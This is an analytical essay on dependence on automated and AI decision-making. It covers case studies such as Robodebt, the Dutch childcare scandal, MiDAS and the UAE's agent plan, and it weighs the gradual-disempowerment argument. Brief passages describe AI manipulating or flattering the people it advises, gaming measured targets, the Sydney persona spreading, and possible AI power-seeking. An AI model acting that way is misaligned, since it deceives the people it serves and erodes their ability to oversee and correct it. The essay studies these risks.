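Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and competitors' models. Gartner, a consultancy, advised companies to pick an approved alternative for each kind of work rather than accept whichever substitute the supplier chose, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality. The advice was reasonable, because a different model can make different decisions. A lender that swaps models has to measure the error rate again and find out whether its reviewers can spot the new model's mistakes.

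About 200 organisations had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find weaknesses in software, and whether they kept access depended on who they were. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept it, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those cut off. A foreign public body could thus lose a tool through a decision it had no say in.

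The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a weak test of dependence because customers had used it for only three days, too little time to lose skills, dismiss staff or rebuild procedures. Most of them also switched to another AI model, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether they could have returned to human decisions. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the work that customers lost. Withdrawing every comparable model after years of use would be a far harder test.

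The supplier can also change a system without withdrawing it. When Fable 5 came back, new safeguards sent some routine coding requests to Opus 4.8, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model had become worse. Customers could adapt or leave, but could not keep the version they had first adopted.

### When a lost skill doesn't matter

Losing most abandoned skills does no harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, for example, but this hasn't made bridges worse. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to get the benefits of automation. In his view, the harm comes when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over.

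Keeping a skill can cost more than it saves. Suppose a firm pays 200,000 a year to keep staff able to work without its software. Each year there is a 2% chance of a long failure, which would cost 5 million without those staff and 1 million with them. Keeping the skill therefore saves an average of 80,000 a year, so the firm would be better off letting it lapse. The firm may also have a cheaper alternative, such as installing a second system or waiting out the failure. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping a process is easy and cheap.

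The argument is weaker when many organisations depend on the same system. One firm's customers can go elsewhere during a failure, but if fifty firms fail together there may be nowhere to go, and none of the fifty has reason to take full account of that harm. An organisation may also want a task back because it dislikes the system's decisions or because its supplier raises the price. If it can't leave, it has little power to bargain, even when the software works perfectly. The ability to withdraw is part of control over a delegated decision, but the firm's calculation doesn't include it.

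### Keeping a way back

Regular practice without the system is the most direct safeguard against losing skill, but people may have to do a lot of it. With the model's original numbers, they have to do a quarter of cases themselves to keep their skill at 0.5, and half to keep it at 0.75. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. Neither can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

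Practice also has to target the skills that fade. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating without the map, since hand-flying alone may exercise the skills they are least likely to lose. In medicine, patients may get worse care while doctors practise without AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when the AI was on.

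Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to deliberately preserve their staff's expertise, because people may otherwise never learn enough to take over from an agent. For beginners, that probably means doing some work unaided before they get an agent, and taking some tests without it.

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would stop using a system. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have one for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A written plan can easily rely on staff and records that no longer exist. Managers could learn more from a drill in which they turn the system off for a random sample of cases, then count how many the staff complete and how many they get wrong. This would measure dependence directly and give the staff some practice.

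A second supplier protects a customer if the first one fails, and strengthens the customer's bargaining position. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and bans switching charges from January 2027. But two suppliers may rent the same data centres or answer to the same government. The June order covered one company's models. If it had covered all American models, a plan to move from Anthropic to OpenAI would have failed. Having a second supplier also does not preserve human skill.

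Permission to automate a decision can carry an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress gave many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The staff who used to do the work may also have gone by the time permission to automate it expires. Whoever decides on renewal can refuse only if the organisation has kept enough people, records and practice to take the work back.

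## Governments that automated decisions about citizens

People on unemployment benefit can't switch to another government if they dislike its software, the way a bank's customers can switch banks. A public agency can also stop people's income, demand money back and take it from their wages. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used these powers on the basis of fairly simple software that compared records or ranked applications by risk. Each agency wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people or more, and stopped only when outsiders forced it to.

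### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The welfare department built it to recover overpayments from people whose benefits depended on their fortnightly earnings. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two differed, the software raised a debt.

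Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops working and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. She has no earnings in those fortnights, so she is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. But the software uses her average income over the year, A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$100. It therefore calculates a debt of A$400 for each fortnight, or A$5,200 in total.

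Cases like hers were predictable. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who advised the later public inquiry explains that income averaging assumes people earn steadily all year. But many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and students' academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Robodebt's division by 26 could be done in a spreadsheet, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said the scheme was "not technically an AI system". The department had used algorithms before, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* identifies the lack of human oversight as what changed. Staff had previously investigated roughly 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, according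 to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The department now expected recipients to explain each mismatch themselves. According to the financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. If they couldn't, the department kept the averaged income figure. Some could not respond at all because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and private collectors pursued some of the debts.

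The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that 381,000 people paid more than A$750 million that they did not owe. Some took out loans or drew on their pension savings to pay. The inquiry also heard about people who killed themselves after receiving notices.

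Individual appeals often succeeded but did not stop the scheme. A tribunal repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, but these decisions were private and each bound the department only in that case. The department did not appeal to a court that could have set a precedent. Instead, the department corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept using the same rule on everyone else.

That changed when Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid office, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying solely on averages, and days later it conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the remaining debts. The scheme had been under heavy public criticism since the end of 2016, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

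The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging did not fit the law. According to the Greens, the commission estimated that the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million, against projected savings of A$1.5 billion. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

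### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare allowances, kept officials involved in its decisions about them. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them why the model had selected each one. DutchNews (2021) reported that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

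The consequences of being selected came mostly from a strictly applied legal rule, under which a parent who could not account for part of a year's childcare costs lost the whole year's allowance. For example, someone who had received €10,000 but couldn't show that she had paid €500 of her own share might have to repay all of it. According to DutchNews (2023), the authority could treat a family as fraudulent for errors as small as sending documents late. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without knowing which document was missing. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to people it had labelled deliberate frauds.

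*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a news report reposted by Against Child Trafficking, describes a student with three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000. She assumed it was a mistake, but the affair took nine years of her life. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) puts the number of people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds at about 26,000. The Dutch government's compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

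It isn't clear how many of these families the model selected. Officials also investigated all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected, which didn't require an algorithm. The model affected who came under suspicion, and its use of citizenship made the selection discriminatory, but the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families however officials had chosen them. BTW Media similarly warns against blaming a single technical cause.

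Correction took longer than in Australia because the courts at first supported the authority. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The national ombudsman had criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, and a few members of parliament and journalists kept up the pressure, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* describes. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 found that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

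Parliament had itself demanded a tougher campaign against fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' report on its second inquiry into the affair, concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public and that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). So all the usual checks on a government can fail if the institutions share the same view of whom to suspect.

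### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the Dutch by letting software decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, MiDAS, started in October 2013 and was "designed to operate without human oversight", according to Bridge Michigan. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period when the actual earnings had varied.

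In 2019, a federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked, based on the claimants' allegations. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person did not answer within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud. The person then owed the benefits, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the benefits, which the state could collect by taking wages and tax refunds. In April 2016, state auditors found that the agency needed to explain better why it had accused people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

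Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed about 50,000 fraud findings against some 40,000 people. Software alone made more than 20,000 of these findings, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Michigan Public (2016) reported that the first state review found 93% of these fully automated findings were wrong.

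The engineer Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that the completed review overturned 44% of the findings in which staff had taken some part, compared with 85% of those made by software alone. The agency didn't assign cases at random, so the difference may not measure how much staff improved accuracy. Either way, staff involvement doesn't excuse an agency for wrongly accusing 44 of every 100 people it finds guilty.

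Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped automated fraud findings that August. This was quick compared with the other two cases, but repairing the damage took much longer. The agency was still reviewing cases in 2017, and the state's supreme court did not rule until July 2022 that victims could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn. By then, some victims had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

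### When silence counts as guilt

In both Robodebt and MiDAS, people who did not reply lost their cases by default. Suppose an agency's software flags 1,000 people, 400 of whom owe nothing. If half of those 400 don't answer the letter, the agency wrongly bills 200 people, even if it judges every reply correctly. If the agency had to prove each debt, nobody would be billed merely because a letter went to an old address. But if gathering evidence cost A$100 per case, doing so for all 1,000 people would cost A$100,000, and avoiding such costs is a large part of why automation looked cheap.

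Under the review formula, a person checks the machine's answer. The staff that Australia removed were more useful because they collected facts the software didn't have. A reviewer who saw only the yearly average and was told to approve or reject the debt could not have replaced them.

When people don't dispute false debts, the agency also misjudges its own performance. In its accounts, someone who pays a false debt because she can't find her payslips looks the same as someone who really was overpaid. A department that measures success by money recovered will therefore count many of its worst errors as successes, and few people inside it will have a reason to look further.

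### England's 2020 school grades

In England, the government reversed an algorithm's decisions about students' grades in four days. After the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the predictions. It used the ranking to distribute a set of grades based mainly on the school's results in earlier years. A student who excelled at chemistry was therefore unlikely to get a top grade if nobody at the school had recently earned one in that subject.

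On August 13, 2020, students received their A-level results, which decide university places. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' predicted grades. Students could appeal only through their schools. After days of protest, the government announced on August 17 that students would get their teacher's predicted grade if it was higher than the model's.

The A-level students who were downgraded all found out on the same morning, and many could point to a mock exam or a teacher's prediction as evidence that the grade was wrong. Robodebt's notices arrived separately over several years, so each recipient could easily believe the mistake was her own. The students' parents lived in every constituency and included journalists, donors and habitual voters, and nobody accused the students of cheating. People on benefits had less influence, and ministers had presented the campaign against them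 as a hunt for fraud.

The influence of wealthy families can't fully explain the fast reversal, because private schools did relatively well under the model, which relied more on teachers' predictions in small classes. The harm was politically dangerous because it reached so many ordinary families at once. Teachers had also already submitted their grades, so the government could switch to them at little cost to the treasury, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up projected savings and facing claims for refunds. Scotland had also reversed its results a week earlier. With only one fast reversal, it's impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

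The fast correction made the new A-level grades harder to compare with those of other years, because the share of entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

### The Emirates' plan for AI agents

The United Arab Emirates intends to delegate far more than any of these governments did. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move 50% of federal government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing it and mastery of AI tools.

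By late 2026 the government had set up much of the machinery but published little about results:

- **May.** The cabinet chose the first services, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already running about 140 AI assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026).
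- **June.** Fifty federal bodies began 90-day projects to build their own agents, Middle East AI News reports.
- **September.** The cabinet got an AI adviser for its own decisions, as Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*.
- **November.** The cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared technical platform called FedAI. An agent called Mira, through which people will be able to request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027 (Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026)). Two days later, the government named FedAI's first 17 partners, according to Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*.

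The stated safeguards include a phased rollout with continuous assessment, training for 80,000 employees and a target of running at least 90% of the systems on secure government infrastructure. An August workshop adopted the principle "human leads, AI enables" and discussed how to classify tasks, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). These measures may protect data and help staff use the tools, but they do less for a resident whom an AI agent wrongly refuses. The November announcement doesn't mention appeals or list any decisions that only a person may make. However, the government is drafting a law on AI in health care that will cover liability and patients' rights.

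The 50% target is also unclear. If one of a ministry's ten services handles 91% of its cases and the others handle 1% each, converting five of the small ones would cover half of its services but only 5% of its cases. In *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company executive, tells Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. He expects fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to remain limited. The government's wording has also varied, from autonomous decision-making in April to models "supported by" agents in November.

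The strategy's target of improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90% has a similar problem. An agency that already gets 95% of its decisions right can't become 90% more accurate, because that would take it past 100%. The target might mean 90% fewer errors, which would raise accuracy to 99.5%, but measuring that would require a published error rate from before the change.

The people under pressure to meet the targets also help define what counts as meeting them. Teams headed by each minister or agency head will set targets and indicators, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A self-assessment will help determine whether a system counts as agentic AI, as Al Hammadi reports in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. A minister could respond by relabelling ordinary software as agentic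 AI, which would be harmless, but could also remove reviewers who slow a service down, because the published criteria reward speed and don't mention wrong decisions.

If an agent did start making serious mistakes, the checks that eventually corrected such mistakes elsewhere would be weaker in the UAE. The country has no political parties, its half-elected national council is advisory, and its laws punish much criticism of the government. People can challenge some official decisions in court, but nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of whom depend on a permit to stay, so they may hesitate to complain. The country's leaders could reverse a bad system very quickly if they wanted to, since few people could block them, but they would first have to hear about the problem.

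### Albania's AI minister

Albania's case is largely symbolic so far, although it appears to have delegated the most. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed a software character called Diella as a minister. Diella had been helping people use government websites, and Rama said it would take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. The decree that formed the government made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister.

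More than a year later, there appears to be no public record of Diella awarding a contract. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Media and Information Agency's account of the government's new purchasing model, says that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Rama said at the model's presentation that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Under the plan, Diella will assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms will no longer have to collect certificates. It will also oversee how officials write specifications and evaluate bids.

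The economy minister's reported timetables for using AI in public purchasing conflict. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) quotes her as saying that it will begin this autumn, while the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that she is aiming for autumn of next year.

Diella therefore has a minister's title but no documented authority over contracts, unlike the credit officer's software, which had much of the real authority without a title. Diella could gain real authority once it compiles the files and oversees the evaluation of bids, even if officials still sign.

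Critics think Diella's title distracts from human corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The agency that built it is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays an investigative journalism network's work. An investigation doesn't establish guilt, but it shows why software can't remove corruption simply by replacing the official who signs. People still choose the software's data, its rules and the company that maintains it.

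### An automated service that works

The three benefit systems are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated public decisions go wrong. Agencies automate many routine decisions without attracting an inquiry, though some of those systems may also be failing unnoticed.

Norway's automated income tax return works well. Employers and banks report wages, interest and debts to the tax authority, whose software fills in each person's return and calculates the tax. Taxpayers can check and change the figures. Since 2008, the authority has usually treated a return as accepted if the taxpayer does nothing by the deadline.

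As with Robodebt, the system's figures stand if the person doesn't respond, and the information comes from much the same sources. But Norway uses yearly income to calculate a yearly tax, whereas Australia used it to guess what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Norwegians also see the figures before they take effect, don't face an accusation of fraud and can correct a return themselves for up to three years. Like other defaults, the service can let mistakes go unnoticed. Someone who doesn't know about a deduction can overpay every year and may never complain.

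### How the cases compare

| Case | What the software could do | Its authority | Appeal | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Average a year's income | Raised debts unless people disproved them | To a tribunal, which could cancel a debt but not the rule | Over 4 years |
| **Dutch benefits** | Rank applications by risk | Chose whom officials checked | To courts that upheld the harsh rule until 2019 | About 6 years |
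| **MiDAS** | Match records and send questionnaires | Found fraud and set penalties | Available, but many missed the notice | 22 months; compensation took years more |
| **England's grades** | Fit students to a school's past results | Set most grades | Only through the school | 4 days |
| **UAE agents** | Carry out tasks in many steps | Meant to make decisions; limits unpublished | No special route announced | Untested |
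| **Albania's Diella** | Answer questions and help with documents | No documented power to award contracts | No decisions to appeal | Not applicable |
| **Norway's tax return** | Calculate tax from reported income | Sets the tax unless people change it | People can correct it themselves | Still in use |

The software's capability is a poor guide to how much harm it did. Robodebt had the simplest rule in the table and produced the most false debts, because the government treated averaged income as proof and applied the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Modern AI agents could read the payslips and detect that a student had stopped working. An agency that used them this way might make far fewer mistakes, but it could also automate complicated judgements that simple software could not make.

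These governments could also have reversed course. Australia could have stopped sending notices on any day between 2015 and 2019 without retraining anyone or finding a new supplier. It continued because stopping would have cost money and embarrassed ministers, while the people paying the false debts had little power to make continuing more expensive. Stopping would be harder for an agency that had come to depend on its software, since people might wait months for their benefits after a court ordered the software shut off.

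## How many separate hand-overs could add up to disempowerment

Robodebt ended because people outside the welfare department could still force the government to stop. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could weaken such outside pressure on companies and governments everywhere, until nobody can make them change what they do. A bank, a ministry and a film studio might each be right to replace people with software, yet together these decisions could leave people with little influence over their society.

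### The argument and its forerunner

The gradual disempowerment argument has five premises:

1. **Need.** Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need human labour and thought.
2. **Replacement.** AI will come to do most of that work better or more cheaply, and organisations that keep relying on people will lose out.
3. **Influence.** Institutions that no longer need people will respond to them less.
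4. **Spread.** When people lose influence in one part of society, they will lose it in the others too.
5. **Failure to stop.** People won't halt the process while they can, and eventually they won't be able to reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues present their case as six claims. They argue separately for the failure to stop, without which the loss would not be permanent. A shorter version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), was published at a machine-learning conference. Both versions are arguments and report no experiments.

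The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar slow loss of influence in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force wants less crime, for example, but its software can only count reported crimes, and one way to lower that number is to make crimes harder to report. Christiano thought people would notice such failures for a while and choose better measures, but that the systems would eventually become too complicated to correct without relying on more systems of the same kind. He expected people to get richer for some time, and to disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong.

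Christiano described this as what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if each AI system follows its instructions.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, sue or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that people have a less visible but more important influence because institutions need their work and cooperation. A café tries to sell coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and they have it mostly because employers need their work. A government pays for schools partly because it needs skilled taxpayers. It also needs the loyalty of its soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament.

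Labour gives people influence only if they can withhold it, or at least threaten to. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, yet treated them with extreme cruelty.

People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and many of them own property. This is an encouraging precedent for a world in which few people work, but today's pensioners also have the support of workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone stopped working, there would be no large group of workers left to support those who don't work.

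History therefore supports a modest version of the premise, that human labour has been one important source of influence among several.

### What happens to income if AI can do the work

Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In the long run, wages in this model converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income converges to zero.

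Suppose that one unit of computing power can do the work of one person, and that a country has 100 million workers. With 100 million units of computing power, workers earn half of all income. With 9.9 billion units, they earn 1%, although nobody's wage has to fall. People could keep some jobs to themselves, as Restrepo allows, and still receive a tiny share of all income.

Many economists expect people to keep valuable jobs because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from operating. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, replies that this depends on the surgeon's time being scarce. If she could run a copy of herself for a dollar an hour, she would never pay a secretary more than that.

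Economists and critics can accept that the cost of a copy of an AI system limits wages, but it is unclear how high that limit would be. Human work could still pay well if computing power stayed scarce and valuable. If computing power became very cheap, wages could fall below what people need to live on.

Tax law may speed up the replacement of workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few equivalent costs for AI. Suppose a worker costs a firm 50,000 in wages and 15,000 in contributions, while software that does the same job costs 60,000. The firm saves 5,000 by switching, but the state loses 15,000 in contributions. A government could remove this advantage by taxing workers and software equally.

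None of this establishes that AI will be able to do nearly all work, or when. Even if it could, most employers face more obstacles than AI companies do, and less pressure to act quickly.

### From taxes on wages to taxes on AI profits

The invented figures below illustrate one way a loss of economic influence could lead to a loss of political influence. They describe a country before and after AI replaces most workers.

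| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 600 | 200 |
| **Profits** | 400 | 1,800 |
| **Tax on wages (30%)** | 180 | 60 |
| **Tax on profits (20%)** | 80 | 360 |
| **Wage tax as a share of revenue** | 69% | 14% |

The government's revenue has risen from 260 to 420, so everyone may be pleased at first. The government uses some of the extra money to support people who have lost their wages. These people, who used to fund the government, now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a democratic government has solved an economic problem in a way that makes everyone rely more on the government staying democratic.

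The government depends on whoever pays profit taxes. If three companies pay most of those taxes, a threat to move their data centres abroad worries ministers more than a strike does. The companies can use this leverage to ask for weaker rules on replacing staff, which would reduce wages further.

Meanwhile the government automates its own offices and much of its police force. This saves money and may reduce corruption, but it also removes officials who might have leaked a document or refused an unlawful order. If a later government cuts the payments, people can protest, but a strike would cost it little revenue, and automated police would break up the crowd if ordered to.

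Voters could interrupt this chain at any point by electing someone else. Rentier states offer some evidence about whether voters would keep that power, because these governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil.

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an example, but researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Alaska has no state income tax and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Residents still vote, with that dividend very much in mind.

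The oil states suggest that a government can stop depending on its citizens' taxes without becoming a dictatorship, at least if its democratic institutions are already strong. But they are evidence about only part of the chain of hand-overs, because even the richest oil monarchy needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, and a heavily automated state might not.

### Could people keep their influence as owners?

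The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects to the gradual disempowerment argument partly on economic grounds. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, who are people. If they did earn money, governments could tax it heavily and distribute the revenue to people. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among fewer people, rather than lost by humanity as a whole.

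Ownership would protect some people much better than others. In the United States, the richest 10% of households own close to 90% of the stock held by households. People who own a little could also get richer and still fall behind. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 15%. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of all wealth has fallen by 84%. This might happen if ordinary investors couldn't invest in the fastest-growing companies.

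Davidson answers that people needn't fall behind, because they could have AI systems invest for them. He also suggests that governments could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend each year on the government's goodwill.

They would still depend on it to protect their property. Kulveit notes that owning something often means being listed in a database that a state or company runs, and that the state's power ultimately enforces the claim. People can also own something without controlling it. Christiano imagined investors whose shares keep rising in value and who try to improve the world with the proceeds, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

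Davidson has the stronger case on the economic question, because the economic argument for disempowerment does not explain why all human owners would lose out together. But if a few hundred owners controlled a society, nearly everyone else would be disempowered, even though humans were technically still in charge.

### What each side means by "aligned"

Davidson objects more broadly that the argument only works if AI is misaligned. If leaders had truthful AI advisers that served their real interests, he argues, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and only a few governments and companies would have to agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing influence despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

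Kulveit replied that he and Davidson were using "aligned" differently. He means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks people could still lose their influence with AI like that. He agrees that they would be safe if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. The definitions explain only part of their disagreement. Davidson answered that even with Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

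Much of what remains depends on whom the AI serves:

| The AI serves | What it might do well | How people could still lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Its developer** | Follow the company's policies reliably | The company's interests may differ from everyone else's |
| **Its user** | Help a citizen appeal against a decision | Users with better AI may defeat the rest |
| **An institution** | Meet a ministry's targets | The targets may harm the people the ministry is for |
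| **Humanity's considered wishes** | Protect people's long-term interests | Nobody knows how to specify these wishes |

An obedient AI could have run Australia's Robodebt scheme more efficiently. This would have required only a department that wanted to recover money and a government that approved.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit argues that powerful AI will probably come from large companies and governments, and that their needs will shape what it is aligned to. In the later exchange with Davidson, he applied this to heads of state. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, its leaders may become like the British monarch, who has no say in many of the things officials do in his name. An AI that serves the president personally would instead move the country towards dictatorship.

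The English monarchy shows that someone can keep a formal right to rule for centuries after losing real authority, but the comparison helps Kulveit less than it seems to. English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. The power also went to other people who wanted it.

The scenario also requires AI that is good enough not to seize power but not good enough to help people keep it. Davidson doubts that this could last, since people would set millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. One of Kulveit's coauthors replied that a solution might go unused if safer AI performed worse, because competitors would choose the less safe version.

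Davidson tried to build a stronger case against his own view. He imagined that customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths about where society is heading. Governments also like to hear that their policies are wise, and eventually hardly anyone has an adviser who would warn them. He found this scenario coherent but still didn't think it likely.

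### When handing over decisions is good for people

If a mayor wants to prevent floods and adopts an AI's drainage plan that works, she gains control over her city, even if she couldn't have drawn up the plan herself. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a serious mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Governments that refused would leave their citizens with worse hospitals and courts.

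This is a good objection to anyone who treats every hand-over as a loss, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, whose proposals include AI delegates to represent people's interests. The mayor, like a patient with her doctor, keeps control if she can find out what the system is doing, correct it and take the job back.

The first of these may be the hardest to preserve. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will increasingly need AI to review AI decisions. An independent reviewing system could help, but one that comes from the same developer or learned from similar data may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

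### Who shapes what people want

People might also hand over influence willingly if their values change. Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a kind of evolution in which ideas survive by spreading from person to person. This dependence on people has limited the harm an idea can do. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the 19th century to a handful today. Ideas that AI systems create and repeat could keep spreading however badly their human followers fared.

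One example of machines passing on a cultural pattern is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona with a little prompting. The episode did little damage, so it is better evidence of how such a pattern could spread than of how dangerous it could become.

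Davidson replies that people would still choose what to read and watch, and would pay for it. He expects that those who fell for harmful ideas would visibly do badly, and that others would copy the people who were doing well. Kulveit answers that culture forms the preferences that guide these choices, and compares adults facing much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by explaining, by showing her new things or by manipulating her, and for this reason the law restricts some of what adults may do to children.

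The comparison makes the danger easy to understand, but it isn't evidence that AI could reshape adults' values so thoroughly. Culture is the most uncertain of the three systems in the argument. It also matters a great deal, because people who had come to welcome their loss of influence would not want to reverse it.

### Would people notice and fight back?

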